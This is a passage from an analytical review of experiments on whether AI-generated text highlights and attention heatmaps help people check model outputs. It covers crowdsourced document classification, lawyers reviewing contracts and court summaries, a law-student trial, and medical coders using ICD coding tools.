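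Most participants in all four groups called the highlights helpful, including those whose accuracy had fallen, so a developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to drop SHAP. People in the SHAP group were the most likely to complain of too many highlights, and they disagreed about which information on the screen had helped them most.

### Good and bad highlights

Kim and colleagues compared methods that differed in several ways at once, including how much text they marked. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), Ramírez, Baez and colleagues varied the quality of the highlights directly. Crowd workers answered a question about each document, such as whether a research abstract described a study of people aged 60 or over, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The abstracts were up to 4,000 characters long, or roughly 600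 words. Workers saw no AI label, so any effect on accuracy came from the highlights.

To collect highlights, the researchers had other workers answer the same questions and mark the text that supported their answers. Two researchers then graded each marked passage as good if it held enough information to answer correctly, suboptimal if it could help but better passages existed, neutral if it gave no information for the decision, or bad if it could lead a reader to the wrong answer. The researchers counted good and suboptimal passages as useful and the rest as not useful.

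In the first experiment, the highlights were useful on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents, depending on the group. Another group saw no highlights, and another saw a heatmap that combined the marks of several workers. If two out of five workers had marked a word, its score was 0.4, and the software gave it 40% of the full colour. It left words with scores below 0.33 uncoloured. Each shade shows what share of the workers chose the word, so it has a fixed meaning, unlike a shade from min-max scaling.

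Ramírez and colleagues report that the first experiment collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 workers. The second used long abstracts and more demanding tasks, and 83% of the documents had useful highlights. In the third, software produced the highlights. Two methods, including an early version of BERTSum, picked sentences that summarized the document. Another marked the passage most likely to answer the worker's question. *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports a total of 27,711 judgments from 1,851 workers, including those who supplied the highlights.

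Ramírez and colleagues found that highlights reduced the effort of classifying documents but did not make people more accurate, and low-quality highlights could make them less accurate. This is evidence that badly placed highlights can do harm even when there is no wrong label for people to follow. The instructions said only that highlighting "might" make the task easier, so the workers knew it might not help.

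The lack of improvement in accuracy is less surprising given that workers first had to pass a qualifying test, which required a perfect score for the Amazon reviews. People who can already tell whether a review is about a book have little room to improve. The abstracts are more informative, since workers needed only 76% to pass.

The grading also doesn't show which kind of unhelpful highlight causes the harm, because neutral and bad passages were both graded as not useful. They are likely to affect readers differently. A neutral passage wastes a few seconds, and the reader may then search the rest of the text, whereas a bad passage appears to answer the question and so gives the reader a reason to stop.

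Earlier research on privacy policies, which are usually long, had a similar result. According to Ramírez and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues (2016) found that highlighting relevant paragraphs helped people label the policies faster without changing their accuracy.

### Checking statements against a contract

The next experiment used people with legal training and a model that was usually right. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked participants to check statements against non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. A typical statement was that the recipient may copy some of the information in some circumstances. Participants decided whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention the matter.

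The model was Flan-T5-3B, a language model the researchers had trained further on contracts of this kind. Its F1 score was 93.1 for supported statements, 89.9 for those the contract did not mention and 75.0 for contradicted ones. BERT-Large, the earlier model, had scored 35.7 on contradictions. Pairing a reviewer with that model would have made little sense, so the researchers recommend checking how good current models are before designing such an experiment.

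The highlights came from Input×Gradient, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to the output by multiplying the token's gradient by its vector. Participants could choose to highlight the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of words, which is about 80 to 330 words in a contract of average length. They could also collapse sections that had no highlights.

All participants had a degree in administration and law, worked in a legal role and had passed a reading test. Each of the five versions of the study had 35 to 40 participants, who judged up to six contracts each. They first answered a separate question to show that they had read the contract, then had seven minutes per statement.

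The study used three methods to make people think before they saw the model's answer. It hid the prediction until the participant asked for it. The button for revealing it appeared only after at least half a minute, and the timing varied so that people could not just wait for it. Participants also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each statement before moving on. On average, they revealed the prediction for just over half of the statements.

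Participants in the highlight version could see the model's prediction and confidence before giving a first answer. They then saw the highlights and answered again. Comparing the two answers shows what changed after the highlights appeared, but the highlights may not have caused every change. The second screen seems to have shown everyone the prediction, so participants who had not asked for it earlier might have changed their answers because of it.

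The table gives the results for each version. "Role" means that participants imagined being a paralegal with a record of past mistakes and could answer "I don't know". "Feedback" means that they learned after each statement whether they were right. The last version replaced the highlighted contract with three highlighted training examples, the ones that had most influenced the prediction.

| Version | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | F1 points below the model alone |
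|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| The same, with role | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| The same, with role and feedback | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| Role, feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Role, feedback and training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

In every version, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone, so no version achieved complementary performance. Feedback significantly increased how often people were right when the model was right. Adding highlights to feedback made little further difference.

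The drop from 26.9% to 14.8% when the model was wrong could easily be chance, though it looks like a sign of overreliance. The model made so few mistakes that these percentages would fit about 7 cases out of 26 and 4 out of 27. One version without highlights scored just as low.

Participants rarely changed their answers after seeing the highlights, and the changes did not favour the right answer. Out of nearly 380 cases, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 11, all where the model was right, and from the right answer to a wrong one in 18. The model was right in 15 of those 18 cases and wrong in the other three. The total of nearly 380 cases is too large for 40 people judging six contracts each, so it probably includes the version with training examples.

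The model's confidence did not help much either. Bansal and colleagues found that, for beer reviews, confidence values were a fairly good guide to which labels people should question. In this experiment, confidence had no clear relation to whether the prediction was right, even after the researchers adjusted the values to make them more accurate. Participants therefore had no good way of knowing which contracts needed a careful reading.

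Participants spent an average of 212 seconds on each statement. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues do not report separate times for the different versions, so the study can't show whether highlights saved time. They estimate that people read about 272 words a minute, at which rate an average contract would take six minutes. Many participants must have skimmed or skipped some of the text, although they had already looked at the contract for the earlier question. They could also search the contract for keywords, which probably reduced how much the highlights could help. For example, a lawyer who wants to know about copying can search for "copy" without a model's help.

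### Cases that the model got wrong

People could check only the cases that a second model flags as likely mistakes. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues call this deferral, and tested whether highlights helped either the second model or the person.

Highlights did not help the second model. GPT-4o, given examples of right and wrong predictions, identified 17.5% of the mistakes without highlights and 15.0% with them. A version of Llama 2 trained for the task identified 10.0% without highlights and 5.0% with them. The test set seems to have contained only about 40 mistakes, so these differences amount to one or two cases. The best result, from a version of GPT-3.5 without highlights, was 30.0%, which would still be too low to use for deciding what people can safely leave unread.

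To test how people would do with a perfect second model, the researchers gave 43 participants only statements that Flan-T5-3B had labelled wrongly and warned them that the model was probably mistaken. Twenty-three participants saw highlights in the contract, and the others saw influential training examples. Together, the participants judged 73 statements and got only 34.2% right, according to the official answers.

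Participants explained whether the highlights or examples had helped them with 55 of the statements. The researchers sorted these comments by theme:

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| The highlights marked relevant information | 49.1% |
| They helped to confirm or adjust a first judgement | 16.4% |
| They marked irrelevant or misleading text | 10.1% |
| They were not helpful | 7.3% |

About half the comments described highlights that led to relevant text, although the model had given the wrong label every time. The model seems to have found the right clause in many of these contracts but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers conclude that instructions should warn people that a model can find the right evidence and still give the wrong answer.

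Misleading highlights sometimes helped people reject the label. One participant noticed that none of the highlighted sentences fitted the model's answer and decided the contract did not discuss the matter. Others said the highlighted sections had wasted their time. These figures combine comments on both kinds of explanation and reflect what people believed about the help they got. Of the 55 comments, 10.1% is five or six.

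The score was low even though participants in a small earlier test had done well without any AI. One possible explanation is that some of the official answers were probably wrong. For example, one statement was that the receiving party may keep some confidential information after returning the rest. The official answer was that the contract did not mention this. But one clause let either party demand the return of all confidential documents, along with a written declaration that the other party had not knowingly kept any. The participant and one of the researchers thought this contradicted the statement, which was also the model's answer.

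That researcher reviewed 29 of the answers and changed 11. The participants' score on those 29 rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the model's rose from 0% to 27.3%. The participants' true score is probably between 34.9% and 79.4%, because the researcher changed an official answer only when their own reasoning matched the participant's, so the review could raise participants' scores but not lower them. The review still suggests that lawyers could reasonably disagree on many of the cases a good model gets wrong, and highlights cannot settle those cases.

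### What length changes

Highlights can save more time on longer documents. On the hard matching questions, the Semantic highlights saved participants nearly nine seconds out of 42, even though the articles were short. They also made checking easier, since participants only had to compare two sentences with nearly the same meaning.

But the time comes from not reading the rest, so more depends on whether the highlights include the right passage. Suppose that a reviewer who reads a whole contract is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the highlights is also right 90% of the time if they include the deciding clause, but only 40% of the time if they don't. If the highlights include that clause in 80% of contracts, the second reviewer's accuracy is:

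0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80

The saving came with a ten-point drop in the reviewer's accuracy. Keeping the drop to two points or less would require highlights that include the clause in 96% of contracts.

Some questions have no deciding clause to highlight. To confirm that a contract says nothing about copying, a reader has to check all of it. A highlight can only show the closest passage, and the reader may then see an answer in it. In the deferral study, the official answer for 56 of the 73 statements was that the contract didn't mention them, but participants gave that answer for only 19 of the 56. Some of those official answers were doubtful, and the study had no comparison group without highlights or examples, so it can't show how much the highlights contributed to this result.

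A longer document also doesn't make the relevant passage easier to judge once the reader has found it. The lawyers in the contract study often had the relevant clause in front of them and still had to work out what it meant. In the matching task, finding the detail was almost the whole job. Its highlights may have worked so well largely for this reason, and also because the software had searched for what the reader needed.

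No experiment has yet tried those task-specific highlights on the contracts. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest that future studies use a similar method as a baseline, marking the words that the statement and the contract share. The Co-occurrence highlights worked in much the same way and beat SHAP. A developer who wants to show model-based highlights to lawyers should first find out whether those highlights do better than this simple word matching.

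## Trials with lawyers and law students

The strongest evidence for attention highlights comes from two experiments on a summarising tool made by Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal information. In the first, two professional editors checked summaries much faster with highlights. In the second, a randomised trial with 206 law students, highlights cut the time for a reading task by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. A separate experiment on disputes over internet domain names found no benefit.

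### Two editors checking summaries

The company's editors, who are trained lawyers, follow new court cases and publish a short summary of what each plaintiff alleges. A model writes the first draft and an editor corrects it. In a blind comparison, editors judged about 75% of the model's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by other editors.

Norkute and colleagues tested two kinds of highlights on this job in 2021. The attention highlights shaded the court case in many shades of blue, based on the model's attention weights. For the source highlights, software compared pairs of adjacent words to find the sentences whose wording best matched the summary, then marked them in a single shade. This method did not use the model's internal numbers. Both versions also coloured an index of pages beside the text, so an editor could jump to the marked pages.

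Both editors had used the editorial tool for more than ten years. In the first round, editor 1 checked 11 cases with attention highlights and then 11 others without highlights. Editor 2 checked the same two batches but had highlights only on the second. Three weeks later, a second round used new cases to compare source highlights with no highlights. The software timed each case from when it appeared until the editor submitted the summary, and the editors did not know they were being timed.

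| Median seconds per case | Attention highlights, round 1 | No highlights, round 1 | Source highlights, round 2 | No highlights, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | 73.3 | 131.7 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Editor 2 | 83.5 | 170.7 | 129.5 | 128.0 |
| Both | 82.9 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 119.5 |

With attention highlights, the median time fell from 148 to 83 seconds (44%), but source highlights saved no time. Both editors were faster with attention highlights. Practice during the session can't explain this, because editor 1 had them first and editor 2 had them last.

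This saving is impressive for experts doing their everyday work, but the editors also got faster without highlights, from a median of 148 seconds in the first round to 119.5 in the second. Editor 1 needed only 72.2 seconds per case without highlights in the second round, about the same as with attention highlights three weeks earlier. The new cases were slightly shorter, at about 15 pages instead of 16, and the editors knew the test software better. Neither seems enough to explain Editor 1's 45% drop, so a median of 11 cases can evidently shift a lot for reasons unrelated to highlights.

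The first-round comparison is still fair, because both editors worked on the same cases and had the highlights at different times. The size of the time saving from attention highlights is less certain, and would be 31% if measured against the second round's 119.5 seconds. The evidence that attention highlights are better than source highlights is even weaker, because their reported times come from different rounds and different cases.

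Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the finished summaries, so the pilot can't show whether the faster editors missed more errors. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate a reading speed of 272 words a minute. At that speed, an editor could read about 670 words in the 148 seconds spent without highlights and 380 in the 83 seconds spent with them. A 16-page court case runs to several thousand words, so the editors must have been skimming even without highlights.

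### What the editors concluded from pale shading

In the interviews, both interviewees felt they had to check the highlight as well as the summary, which may explain why the source highlights failed. One editor said that relying on a single marked section "doesn't feel like I've done my full job as a reviewer". Source highlights also can't show what the summary left out, because they mark text that resembles the summary. Word matching worked better in Kim and colleagues' experiment with news articles, but readers there only had to find the article that contained the summary's details.

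Attention highlights covered more of the case. The darkest words usually matched what was already in the summary, while paler words often marked further details, which the editors sometimes added. In one case, the summary wrongly described an insurance dispute as a car accident, and the highlighted text helped an editor notice and correct the mistake. Developers hope highlights will help in this way, but this is a single anecdote.

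The pale shading also led one editor to a riskier conclusion. After seeing light blue throughout a case but no injuries, the editor felt confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". But the model does not produce attention weights by searching for injuries. If it made little use of a passage about injuries, the summary would probably omit them and the passage would probably be pale. The editor could then take the missing colour as confirmation that the summary was complete.

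Norkute and colleagues think the editors were faster with attention highlights partly because they trusted them more. If so, the editors saved some of that time by checking less, and we could only tell whether that was safe by measuring quality.

### A randomised trial with law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model's attention highlights on a larger group. Two of the four researchers worked at Thomson Reuters, including Norkute, who had led the pilot. ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the experiment, and a contract gave the researchers full freedom to publish the results.

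Between January and April 2022, 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The complaints concerned racial discrimination at work, fraud in a property company and an attempt to collect a debt. The students answered 20 multiple-choice questions with the text in front of them. One question asked in which state a debt collector had its address for service. Students also rated whether each plaintiff should win and explained why. The research assistants who wrote the questions did not know about the highlights, so they could not have tailored the questions to them.

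The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four groups, which received no AI help, a one-sentence summary, highlights, or both. Students had no time limit, and each was paid $20 regardless of speed or accuracy.

Students with highlights alone finished all three complaints in an average of 941 seconds, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds students without AI took. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in every group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how they rated the plaintiffs' cases, in how likely they were to scroll to the end, or in the length, reading level or originality of their explanations.

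The summary alone saved no time, perhaps because it answered few of the questions. For the discrimination case, it stated only that the defendant had given the plaintiff different terms of employment because of his race, which answers one of the six questions on that complaint. The summary and highlights together saved some time, but less than highlights alone.

This is the best evidence so far that attention highlights can help, because readers with legal training were randomly assigned to see them or not, the documents were real, and the questions had clear answers. Nielsen and colleagues first tried the task with crowd workers, whose accuracy was too low for a meaningful experiment even when they were paid more for correct answers. Experiments with crowd workers may therefore miss benefits that appear only when people can understand the documents.

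### How certain the saving is

The researchers had registered their planned analyses in advance but had not predicted a result, and they describe their comparisons of the groups' times as post hoc. The difference between highlights alone and no AI was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.01 on a standard t-test. Assuming about 50 students in each group, that p-value corresponds to a difference of roughly 2.6 standard errors. This gives an approximate margin of error for the saving of 397 seconds:

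standard error ≈ 397 / 2.6 ≈ 150 seconds

95% interval ≈ 397 ± (2 × 150) ≈ 100 to 700 seconds

The true saving could therefore be from about 7% to 52%. Highlights very probably saved time, but a firm can't count on saving 30%.

The finding of no loss in accuracy has a similar margin of error, about five percentage points with groups of this size. The trial could easily have missed a fall in accuracy from 87% to 82%, which would raise the share of wrong answers by more than a third, from 13% to 18%. Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the highest- and lowest-scoring groups were equivalent, but they counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation (about seven percentage points here) as equivalent.

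The other measures of quality mostly reflect effort. A long explanation in the student's own words suggests the student took the task seriously, but its legal reasoning may still be bad, and no expert graded the explanations.

The 30% figure also comes from a comparison that fits the reviewer's job poorly, because students in the highlights-only group saw no AI output that the highlights could help them check. The saving was smaller against a prediction-only baseline, which compares students who saw only the summary with students who saw both the summary and highlights. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that too much assistance can reduce the benefit. But the summary alone did not slow students down, so it is unclear why adding it to highlights would. The difference between the two groups with highlights was only weakly significant (p < 0.1) and may be partly chance. If so, the highlights-only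 group may have been unusually fast, and the real benefit of highlights would be somewhat less than 30%.

### Documents the AI had summarised well

Thomson Reuters supplied 100 randomly selected complaints with the model's summaries. Two attorneys independently judged whether each summary was ready to publish, and both approved 58 of them. The researchers chose the trial's three complaints from those 58, excluding any that were too long for the model so that the shading could cover the whole document.

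The researchers wanted to test AI assistance that was working well and acknowledge that the effect of AI mistakes is a key question for further research. In the editors' daily work, though, 42 of those 100 summaries would have failed to satisfy at least one attorney. Highlights may also be worse for those cases, because a model that gets the subject of a case wrong may have drawn on the wrong passages.

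Even with a bad summary, the researchers would have learned little about overreliance, because the students were not checking the AI's work. They had to find facts in a complaint to answer multiple-choice questions, and the model had not proposed any answers. A reviewer sees the AI's answer from the start and can accept it without finding the evidence.

In Ramírez and colleagues' experiments on highlight quality, crowd workers who always got useful highlights decided faster than those without highlights on two of three datasets, which fits the law students' results. Bad highlights could reduce accuracy. When none of the highlights were useful, however, workers were about as fast as without them, or faster. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned that the highlights were useless and began to ignore them. People using a tool that is usually right have little chance to learn to ignore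 its highlights, so they may still follow them when the tool fails.

### Where the students spent their time

One worry about highlights is that people will read only the coloured parts. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, looked for signs of this in the same experiment by comparing students who saw only the summary with those who also saw highlights. The software recorded the top and bottom lines visible on each student's screen every second, and the researchers used this to calculate the share of reading time for which each part of the complaint was visible.

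The two groups divided their time almost identically across each complaint. The share of time spent on the text before any given point differed between the groups by at most 4 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The time spent on a passage also did not closely follow how heavily it was shaded.

Nielsen and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that highlights need not make lawyers neglect the rest of a document. But a screen shows shaded and unshaded lines together, and scroll records don't show which of them the student was reading. A clause's share of the viewing time can also stay the same while the time itself falls. If highlights cut a student's time on every part of the document by 30%, a clause that would have been on view for 60 seconds would be on view for only 42. The records therefore can't rule out that students read the whole document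 less carefully.

Students with highlights moved more steadily from beginning to end through one of the three complaints, a property fraud case, so the highlights may have changed the order in which they read it. The reported p-value is below 0.0001, but the test seems to have treated thousands of scroll readings as independent observations, even though many came from the same student. Doing so can make a chance pattern look like a real effect.

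These results do not explain the time saving. The shading may have led students to the answers. In the 2024 analysis, students with highlights were no more accurate on questions whose answers were highlighted, but accuracy is a weak test of this explanation because the students had unlimited time and could keep looking until they found the right passage. A better test would be whether they answered those questions faster, and the software recorded the time of each answer.

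Another possible explanation is that highlights reassured students, who then stopped checking sooner. When 68 of the students rated how well they thought they had done, the averages ranged from 3.5 out of 5 without AI to 4.1 with both kinds of help. The difference was not significant, but with about 17 students per group, only a very large difference would have been. The scroll comparison can't confirm or rule out this explanation either, because it left out the students who saw highlights alone, the group with the 30% saving.

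Highlights that save time mainly by reassuring people could make reviewers miss the AI's errors.

### Disputes over domain names

When someone registers an internet address that resembles a company's trademark, the company can ask a panel at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) to transfer the address. The company must show that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the address, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

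Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, trained a model to predict the outcomes of such disputes and used its attention weights to highlight the case text. The model could predict decisions, but in a test with 61 people the highlights "did not demonstrably improve human decision speed or accuracy". Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, called the approach "ineffective for decision support".

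This result is weaker than that verdict suggests. If the 61 people were divided into two groups and their times varied as much as the law students' did, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a 30% saving in time. It could have had a better chance if each person worked both with and without highlights. Under either design, failing to find a benefit doesn't contradict the student trial, but it does count against assuming that attention highlights will save time on every legal task.

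Branting's explanation is that litigants and adjudicators do not reason with attention weights. On this view, a useful explanation has to refer to legal rules or facts in the case. A dark patch over a company's name shows that the name received a high weight, but the reader still has to work out why it matters. The statement "the domain name contains the whole trademark" connects a fact to one of the three things the company has to prove.

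Branting and colleagues therefore built a second, two-stage system. In the first stage, separate models predict 46 factual features from the text, such as whether the address contains the whole trademark. The second stage predicts the outcome from those features, so a reader can check each one against the case. Branting also warns that methods such as LIME, which explain a prediction after the fact, may mislead people about its real basis. He bases his argument for the two-stage design on the tasks that litigants and adjudicators face, and acknowledges that the field badly lacks studies of what help people need when they represent themselves in court.

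### Finding a passage and judging a case

The three experiments used attention highlights for quite different jobs.

| | Editors | Law students | Domain-name disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct a summary | Answer questions about a complaint | Decide a dispute |
| Model | Writes summaries | Writes summaries | Predicts outcomes |
| Participants | 2 | 206 | 61 |
| Time with highlights | 44% lower (median) | 30% lower (mean, highlights alone) | No demonstrable change |
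| Accuracy with highlights | Not measured | No significant change | No demonstrable change |

The law students could usually tell when they had found the right passage, and for many questions finding it completed the task. A person deciding a domain-name dispute may find the relevant sentences quickly but still have to judge whether they prove bad faith. Participants in the contract experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues similarly had to work out what a clause meant. The editors had to both search and judge, and the pilot measured only how long the work took.

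This is the most plausible explanation for the different results, but the student trial gives it little direct support. If the highlights had worked by leading students to the right passages, they might have spent a larger share of their time there, but the scroll records show no such change.

The attention weights also had different roles in the two models. The summarising tool uses a pointer-generator network, a design from 2017 that can either generate the next word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source text. The probability of each possible next word combines the two:

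*P*(word) = *g* × *P*_vocabulary(word) + (1 − *g*) × *A*(word)

Here *g* is the probability of generating instead of copying, and *A* is the total attention on that word wherever it occurs in the source. If *g* is 0.4 and "insurance" receives 0.5 of the attention, copying alone gives the word a probability of (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.30. The attention weights directly affect which words the model copies. In the classifiers Jain and Wallace tested, by contrast, the weights could often change greatly without changing the prediction.

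A summarising model also has to pick out who did what to whom, which is much of what a lawyer wants from a complaint. A model that predicts outcomes may give weight to any words that tend to appear with a particular result, even if they have no bearing on the merits of the case. Highlights from the summarising model might therefore be more useful, even for the same task. To test this, researchers would need to give both kinds of highlights to people working on the same documents.

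The results of the pilot and the student trial may not apply to newer language models. Both used highlights from one model that Thomson Reuters had trained on 800,000 court cases and their editors' summaries. A firm that displayed attention weights from a current general-purpose model would show its lawyers different highlights, so it would have to measure the time saved and the errors missed for itself. The later legal experiments that Nielsen and colleagues describe gave people a language model as an assistant instead of highlights. In one, law students who used the model on four drafting tasks worked faster, sometimes much faster, with little or no change in quality.

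## Trials with clinicians and medical coders

Doctors and hospital staff also have to label large amounts of text, and researchers have built AI tools that suggest labels for them to check. Most trials of these tools provide little evidence about heatmaps, because the researchers either measured opinions instead of decisions or tested heatmaps together with other features. The best evidence on whether a heatmap helps clinicians reject bad AI advice comes from an experiment with chest X-rays.

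### Sorting research abstracts

Carvallo and colleagues asked five medical experts from different specialties to sort 200 abstracts each by study type, using the researchers' browser extension for Epistemonikos. The extension gave words with more attention weight a darker background, darker letters or a longer bar underneath, or left the abstract plain. After each abstract, the expert rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's stated probability had been.

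The table gives the average ratings for the highlighted words. Carvallo and colleagues show the two missing averages only in a chart.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The experts gave the model's probability an average rating above 4 for every type of article, whichever display they were using, and found it much more helpful than the shaded words.

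The model's accuracy may partly explain this. XLNet labelled about 97% of the test documents correctly, so a high probability was nearly enough to judge a label by. If the experts' abstracts were similar to the test documents, only about 30 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and there were few errors for the highlights to expose. The model was weaker on broad syntheses, finding only 77% of them, but the experts did not rate the highlights any higher for those.

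The low ratings for bars are more surprising. People generally judge lengths more accurately than shades of colour, and Schuff and colleagues found that bars of a different design stopped long words from seeming more important. A designer may have to choose between a display people read accurately and one they like using.

The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Lower scores are better, except for performance, where Carvallo and colleagues treat a higher score as better.

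| | Plain text | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Physical demand | 25.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Time pressure | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Performance | 61.6 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for mental demand, time pressure and effort. But the experts felt they performed best, and were least frustrated, with plain text, perhaps because they already knew the ordinary Epistemonikos page. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of around 25 for mental demand. If each expert filled in the questionnaire once per display, each average for mental demand has a standard error of about 25 / √5 = 11 points, so the nine-point advantage of background colour over plain text could easily be chance.

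With only five experts, one person's strong dislike of bars could noticeably lower the average ratings. In a second phase, the experts could choose their own display or turn the highlights off. Carvallo and colleagues don't report these choices, which would have measured preference more directly than the ratings. They also don't report how accurately or quickly the experts sorted the abstracts, so the study can't show whether highlights helped. In other experiments, people's opinions were a poor guide to this. Most people in Kim and colleagues' matching experiment called the SHAP highlights helpful, although accuracy fell with them. So highlights that experts rate 2 out of 5 might still save them time.

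### A separate heatmap for each diagnosis code

Medical coders read the record of each patient's hospital stay and summarise it as a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which health services use for payment and statistics. The American version of the tenth edition, ICD-10, has around 68,000 diagnosis codes. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a coder at one Chinese hospital takes over half an hour per case, and that a national survey in 2020 found only about 67% of diagnosis codes in larger Chinese hospitals were accurate.

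A record usually needs several codes, each supported by different words. A single heatmap would mix the evidence for all of them, so many coding models use per-label attention, which computes a separate set of weights for each code. Typically, the model learns a separate vector **q** for each code and scores each word in the record by **q** · **h**ᵢ, where **h**ᵢ is the word's vector. It converts these scores into weights as in ordinary attention, then uses the weighted mixture of word vectors to calculate that code's probability. The table shows invented weights for five words.

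| | cough | pneumonia | diabetes | metformin | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia code | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes code | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.115 | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.05 |

A heatmap of attention averaged across codes would shade "pneumonia" and "diabetes" almost equally, and the coder would have to work out which word belonged to which code. With per-label attention, the coder can click on the diabetes code and see shading on "diabetes" and on "metformin", a diabetes drug. If the shaded words were "mother had diabetes", the coder could reject the code at once.

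Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, explain that coders should include an earlier illness only if it affected the patient's care during the current stay. A heatmap may correctly mark "diabetes" in the medical history, but the coder still has to find out whether anyone treated it during this stay.

Per-label heatmaps also don't help coders find a code that the model failed to suggest, because there is no label to click on. A coder who checks each suggested code against its shaded words could approve the whole list without reading the passage that calls for another code.

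Per-label attention also doesn't remove the doubts about whether attention weights show which words produced an output.

### Four trials of coding tools

Researchers have tested at least four coding tools with professional coders. Gao and colleagues built one called CliniCoCo, and Dai and colleagues compared three models in a Taiwanese hospital. *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier Taiwanese system. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Easy-ICD. The table compares coding with AI and coding by hand.

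| Tool | Coders | Highlights in the trial | Time with AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 system (2021) | 8 | None: only in a separate training panel | No significant change | Median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922 |
| CliniCoCo (2024) | 9 | A heatmap for each code, in the full version | 30–40% lower | Senior coders' F1 score rose from 0.72 to over 0.93 |
| Easy-ICD (2025) | 15 | None described | 46% lower for long notes, no significant change for short ones | 62% to 67% for long notes, 60% to 70% for short ones (neither significant) |
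| Hospital trial (2026) | 10 | Key terms, with one of three models | Lower with all three models | Described as maintained |

None of the trials isolated the effect of highlights, because none compared the same suggested codes with and without them.

The trial of the 2021 system tested its code suggestions without its attention highlights. The highlights were in a panel for teaching new coders, where clicking on a code marked the words that supported it. Coders in the trial received only the patient's record number and the predicted codes. Their median time was 5 minutes 39 seconds without the suggestions and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them.

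The F1 score improved for six of the eight coders and fell slightly for the other two. The lowest starting score rose from 0.652 to 0.892, and the highest fell from 0.980 to 0.951. However, each coder worked on ten cases without the predicted codes and then on five different cases with them. Easier cases or practice could therefore explain part of the gain, and an unusually low first score would tend to rise anyway.

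Gao and colleagues' study of CliniCoCo comes closest to a test of heatmaps, because it compared coding by hand with two versions of the tool. The simple version showed only the predicted codes. The full version added a heatmap for each code, similar past cases with their codes, and a slider for showing more or fewer suggestions. Nine coders worked on the same ten records, each either coding by hand or using one version of the tool. Coders with the full version found more of the right codes and chose fewer wrong ones than those with the simple version, but took slightly longer.

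The heatmap, the slider and the past cases may each have contributed to that improvement. The simple version also left out methods that Gao and colleagues used to improve the predictions, so its suggested codes may have been worse. In the interviews, coders praised the past cases and said they preferred to set the slider to show more codes. Gao and colleagues report no comments about the heatmap.

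The experiment also had only nine coders, divided among three levels of experience and three ways of working, an average of one person per combination. One especially good senior coder could have produced the rise from 0.72 to 0.93. Still, the results suggest that the tool did not replace knowledge of coding. Senior and junior coders using the full version did better than either people or the model alone (complementary performance), but interns using it did worse than the model alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the interns' result to their limited knowledge of coding.

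In the hospital trial, Dai and colleagues followed ten coders for 13 weeks in late 2024 as they coded 10,688 usable records in their normal work. Each week, a rota assigned each coder to work by hand or with one of three models. One, a hierarchical attention network (HAN), highlighted key terms for the codes it predicted. The other two, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral, were language models, and Dai and colleagues don't describe any highlights for them.

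HAN saved the least time of the three, and it was less likely than BioMistral to get positive ratings from coders. It was also by far the least accurate model, with an F1 score of 0.22 on the trial's records, compared with 0.53 for PubMedGPT-2 and at least 0.75 for BioMistral. Good highlights could not have made up for so many wrong or missing codes, so these results don't show that highlights were useless. Coders didn't know which model they were using, though the highlighted terms may have made HAN recognisable.

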